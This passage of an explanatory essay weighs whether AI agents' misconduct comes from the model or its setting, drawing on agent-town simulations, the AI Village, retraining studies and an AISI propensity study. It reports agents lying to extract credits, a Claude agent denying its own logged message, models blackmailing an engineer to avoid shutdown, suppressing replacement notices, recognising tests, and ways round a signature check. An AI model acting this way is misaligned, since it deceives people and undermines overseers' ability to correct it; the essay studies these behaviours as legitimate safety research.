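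The models' ranking depends on which kind of misconduct one counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In a typical deception, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down without a gift, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. But the Claude agents had fifteen days in which to lie and the Grok agents had only four, and the two towns had similar numbers of confirmed lies per day.

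The mixed town provides real figures for a table like the bank's. Akkil and colleagues compared the percentage of each model's actions that were crimes in a town where every agent ran that model with the percentage in the mixed town.

| Model | Town of its own | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

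The model accounts for about 75% of the variation among these eight rates, the type of town for 9%, and particular pairings of model and town for 16%. In Chupilkin's markets, structure accounted for more than the model did. The two results are compatible because Chupilkin changed the rules of exchange, whereas Akkil and colleagues kept every rule the same and changed only an agent's neighbours.

Most of the interaction comes from Grok, whose rate fell by about 90% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think the more law-abiding majority restrained it. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil describes behaviour spreading from agent to agent. An agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the hour, and crime spreads the same way. If so, ten Grok agents may have provoked one another in a way that three among calmer neighbours could not. The comparison is rough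 because one rate comes from four days of collapse and the other from three agents in a town that lasted much longer.

The company puts more weight on the Claude agents, who committed no crimes among themselves but some in the mixed town. It concludes that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The paper reports three crimes in 8,168 actions by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, all by the same agent. At that rate, ten Claude agents acting at the same pace in their own town would have committed about 15 crimes instead of none, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But one agent in one run is weak evidence of a general tendency. The Claude agents also lied less in the mixed town, where none of the 12 confirmed deceptions came from them.

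Even the model an agent runs on does not fully explain its behaviour. Three agents in the mixed town ran on the same Gemini model. Two of them, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper counts there (the company counts 352), while the third, Anchor, committed three. Because all three shared a model and a town, the difference must come from their roles, their histories or luck.

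Akkil and colleagues tested less expensive models, not each company's best, and the company says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models. The results still count strongly against the idea that good rules will produce good behaviour from any agent. They count less against the design version, because the designers chose to give the agents a tool for arson. If they had removed the tools for punching, stealing and burning, no town would have recorded any crimes. Akkil and colleagues similarly recommend software that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent's reasons. Such software would not have stopped the Claude agents from lying about their credits, because they lied in ordinary messages.

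### Neighbours with different habits

The AI Village, run by the non-profit AI Digest, offers a less controlled comparison of models. Its agents have their own computers, share a group chat and work for weeks on goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich followed the project as an outside observer while it grew from four agents to 27, and describes it in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

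The agents respond differently to the same instructions. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a die every day, and any that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the group's code without being caught. One tried to add an omelette. Some announced in the chat that they were the saboteur, and others were so inclined to be helpful that they could hardly act as one. When the group planned a scavenger hunt, OpenAI's o3 started on a flowchart and proposed a dashboard. Shaastra describes a DeepSeek agent that appointed itself taskmaster and demanded a status report every 30 seconds.

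These habits may not all come from the models. Each agent keeps notes on its past sessions and reads them before starting again, so a chance event early on can become a lasting habit. A fair test would be to swap o3's and DeepSeek's notes and see whether the flowchart habit moved with them. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder of AI Digest, told Shaastra that the Village is more like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study than a controlled experiment.

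Some failures depended on both the agent and the group. During the egg game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 posted a message that revealed it was a saboteur, then denied posting it. Another agent produced logs showing when the message was posted. Sonnet insisted that the others had confused its private memory with the public chat, and some of them began to doubt the record. The agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A more careful model might never have posted the message or denied it. A rule that the log settles such disputes would have helped the group regardless of which model was lying.

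Kozobarich expects better models to hallucinate less and use their tools more reliably, but doubts that they will automatically make better workplaces. Groups will still need to settle what counts as evidence, and to keep records that somebody reads. This is plausible, but it can't be tested in the Village because the agents, goals and working hours there have changed.

Testing newer and older models in the same situation shows more clearly what the newer ones fix. Newer models do not always behave better. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. When a newer model does behave better, it may be partly because it recognised that it was being tested. In that case, some of the improvement comes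 from the test setting and may disappear outside it.

### Can a developer change the agent?

If retraining works, the design version is a stronger claim about people than about AI, because developers can retrain a model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates when retraining works.

Kutasov and colleagues began with fictional tests in which Claude 4 models sometimes used an unethical way to achieve a goal when one was available, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had been conversations without tools. They concluded that the models had learned how to behave as chatbots but not as agents, and fell back on what they had absorbed from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous machines. Training was thus partly responsible for the difference between the two settings. The same model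 also behaved worse when the scenario called it something other than Claude.

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the agent's values | about 30 million | 3% |
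| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of the right action helped a great deal when they included good reasons, but only a little without them, even in the thousands. The last row is more surprising, because in that training the model only advised users who could get what they wanted by breaking a rule or evading oversight. It took no actions and faced no dilemma itself. This worked as well as the largest set of examples that closely imitated the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial, since misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

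Training on imitations of the test also made the test less informative, because it lowered misconduct on the test without lowering it on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. The model trained to give advice did better on the audits as well.

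Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data on older models in fictional scenarios and highlighted those that carried over best, while Lindsey describes the company's wider experience seven months later, after Claude models had attacked real systems. Neither gives a figure for how often training carries over to a new setting, so a developer cannot yet assume that it will.

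This weakens any general form of the design version but doesn't give retraining a clear advantage. Three million tokens is little text by the field's standards, and few reorganisations would cut misconduct from 22% to 1%. Using a newer model also nearly closed the ethical gap between Shen and colleagues' consultancies and single agents. But Srinivasan and colleagues restored their teams' performance without retraining, by writing down the safety requirements and appointing a safety lead. Most of the other structural changes they tried failed, and most of the extra training on close imitations also failed to carry over.

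No one has yet run an experiment that fills in all four cells of the bank's table for a real fault, by testing both the original and the retrained model in both the original and the reorganised team. The experiment would also have to record what each remedy cost. Until then, comparing the best result from one study with the best from another mostly shows which study's fault was easier to fix.

### Do goals matter more in a capable agent?

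There is an argument that the agent will matter more as models improve. The limits of Simon's ant show only where it gets stuck. As agents get better at coping, the differences between them will come less from their limits and more from their goals.

Suppose the bank's payment software is supposed to release no large loan without a signature, but each way round the check has a one in ten chance of working. An agent that tries *k* independent ways gets through with probability

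1 − 0.9ᵏ.

An agent that wants to evade the check and can think of one way to do it succeeds 10% of the time. An agent that can think of ten ways succeeds 65% of the time, and one that can think of fifty succeeds 99.5% of the time. An agent that doesn't want to evade the check never does, however clever it is. The difference in evasion rates between a badly motivated agent and a well-meaning one is therefore 10 percentage points when both can think of only one way, and more than 99 when both can think of fifty.

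Capable agents may also change the structure meant to contain them, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did when they found a way to exchange messages. In less dramatic settings, agents have so far made little use of such opportunities. Agents in Emergence World could write new tools and add them to their town if enough neighbours approved. The Claude town added 32 articles to its constitution, but the five towns together produced only two new tools, which agents used nine times in total.

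A large study from AISI partly tests the argument. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) placed 23 models in 11 office scenarios where the models could do something their users would not want, such as suppressing a message that recommended replacing the model. The researchers varied 12 features of each scenario independently and collected more than 600,000 runs. They called six features strategic because these should matter to an agent pursuing its own ends. The strategic features included a conflict between the agent's goals and those of the people around it, a threat to replace it, and whether the misconduct would work. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and an instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

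They measured each effect by how much it multiplied the odds of misconduct, using the model

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂),

where *b* sets the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. Goal conflict multiplied the odds by about 1.5, depending on the models' capability. An effect of that size would raise a rate of 5% to 7.3%, and a rate of 40% to 50%. On this scale, a change in the setting can add more percentage points for a worse-behaved model without any interaction. The bank's invented table has an interaction even so, since the team multiplies model A's odds by nearly 13 and model B's by about 3.

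If agents become more purposeful as they become more capable, strategic features should explain more of the misconduct of more capable models. These features explained between 30% and 70% of the misconduct for most models, with no clear trend with capability. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that a different choice of features might have produced a different split, which is the bank's sampling problem again. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had little effect, although it should have mattered to an agent that cared about results. The researchers caution that this feature tended to be subtler than features such as goal conflict, and that they do not know how well the models' beliefs about it matched what the researchers intended.

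More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, which does fit the argument, and the effects were largest in the Claude 4.5 family. Much of this came from a scenario in which the user asked for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips before a deadline. When the model's stated goals conflicted with the user's, it often asked for clarification instead of sending the email. Järviniemi and colleagues think this could be ordinary caution. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they were being tested. The most capable group in the study included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a trend could have appeared since.

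The effects of the features varied by developer. Adding irrelevant text to a scenario increased misconduct by Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's. Models also differ in how readily they conform to a majority. Such quirks are hard to explain by goals, and they suggest that the models in the study still had many of the limits that, according to the argument, should fade.

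Greater capability makes an agent's goals matter more relative to its cognitive limits, but not relative to its environment. Two perfectly capable agents with the same goal would do the same thing in the same situation, and both would respond to every change in it. If developers gave all their models similar goals, the structure of the system might explain nearly all the remaining differences in behaviour.

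### What a structuralist can answer

Someone who favours structural explanations can reply that an agent's goals are learned, and are therefore the effect of an earlier structure. Claude's reluctance to blackmail engineers came from documents, examples and rewards that people at Anthropic chose, and those people worked under deadlines in an organisation of their own.

That is true, but it does not help the bank, which has to deal with whatever goals the model already has. The reply also has the same weakness as Simon's decision to count memory as part of the environment, since it counts retraining as a structural remedy too.

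An agent can act only through the channels available to it. To release a loan, it needs software that accepts its instruction. If the software locks after two failed attempts, the agent that knows fifty ways round the check succeeds at most 19% of the time. If there is no way round the check, the agent never succeeds, whatever its goals. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations. All four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left a connection open although the instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Closing the connection would have prevented these incidents regardless of the models' motives.

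How much this reply applies depends on what the agent is for. The bank can lock its payment software, but a loan agent is useless unless it can write to customers and recommend decisions, and it can do harm through both. Software can check whether a signature is present much more easily than whether a sentence is honest, so the bank would have to read what its agents write, including their reasoning. Lindsey warns that this kind of monitoring may become less effective as models improve, because they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is already much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.
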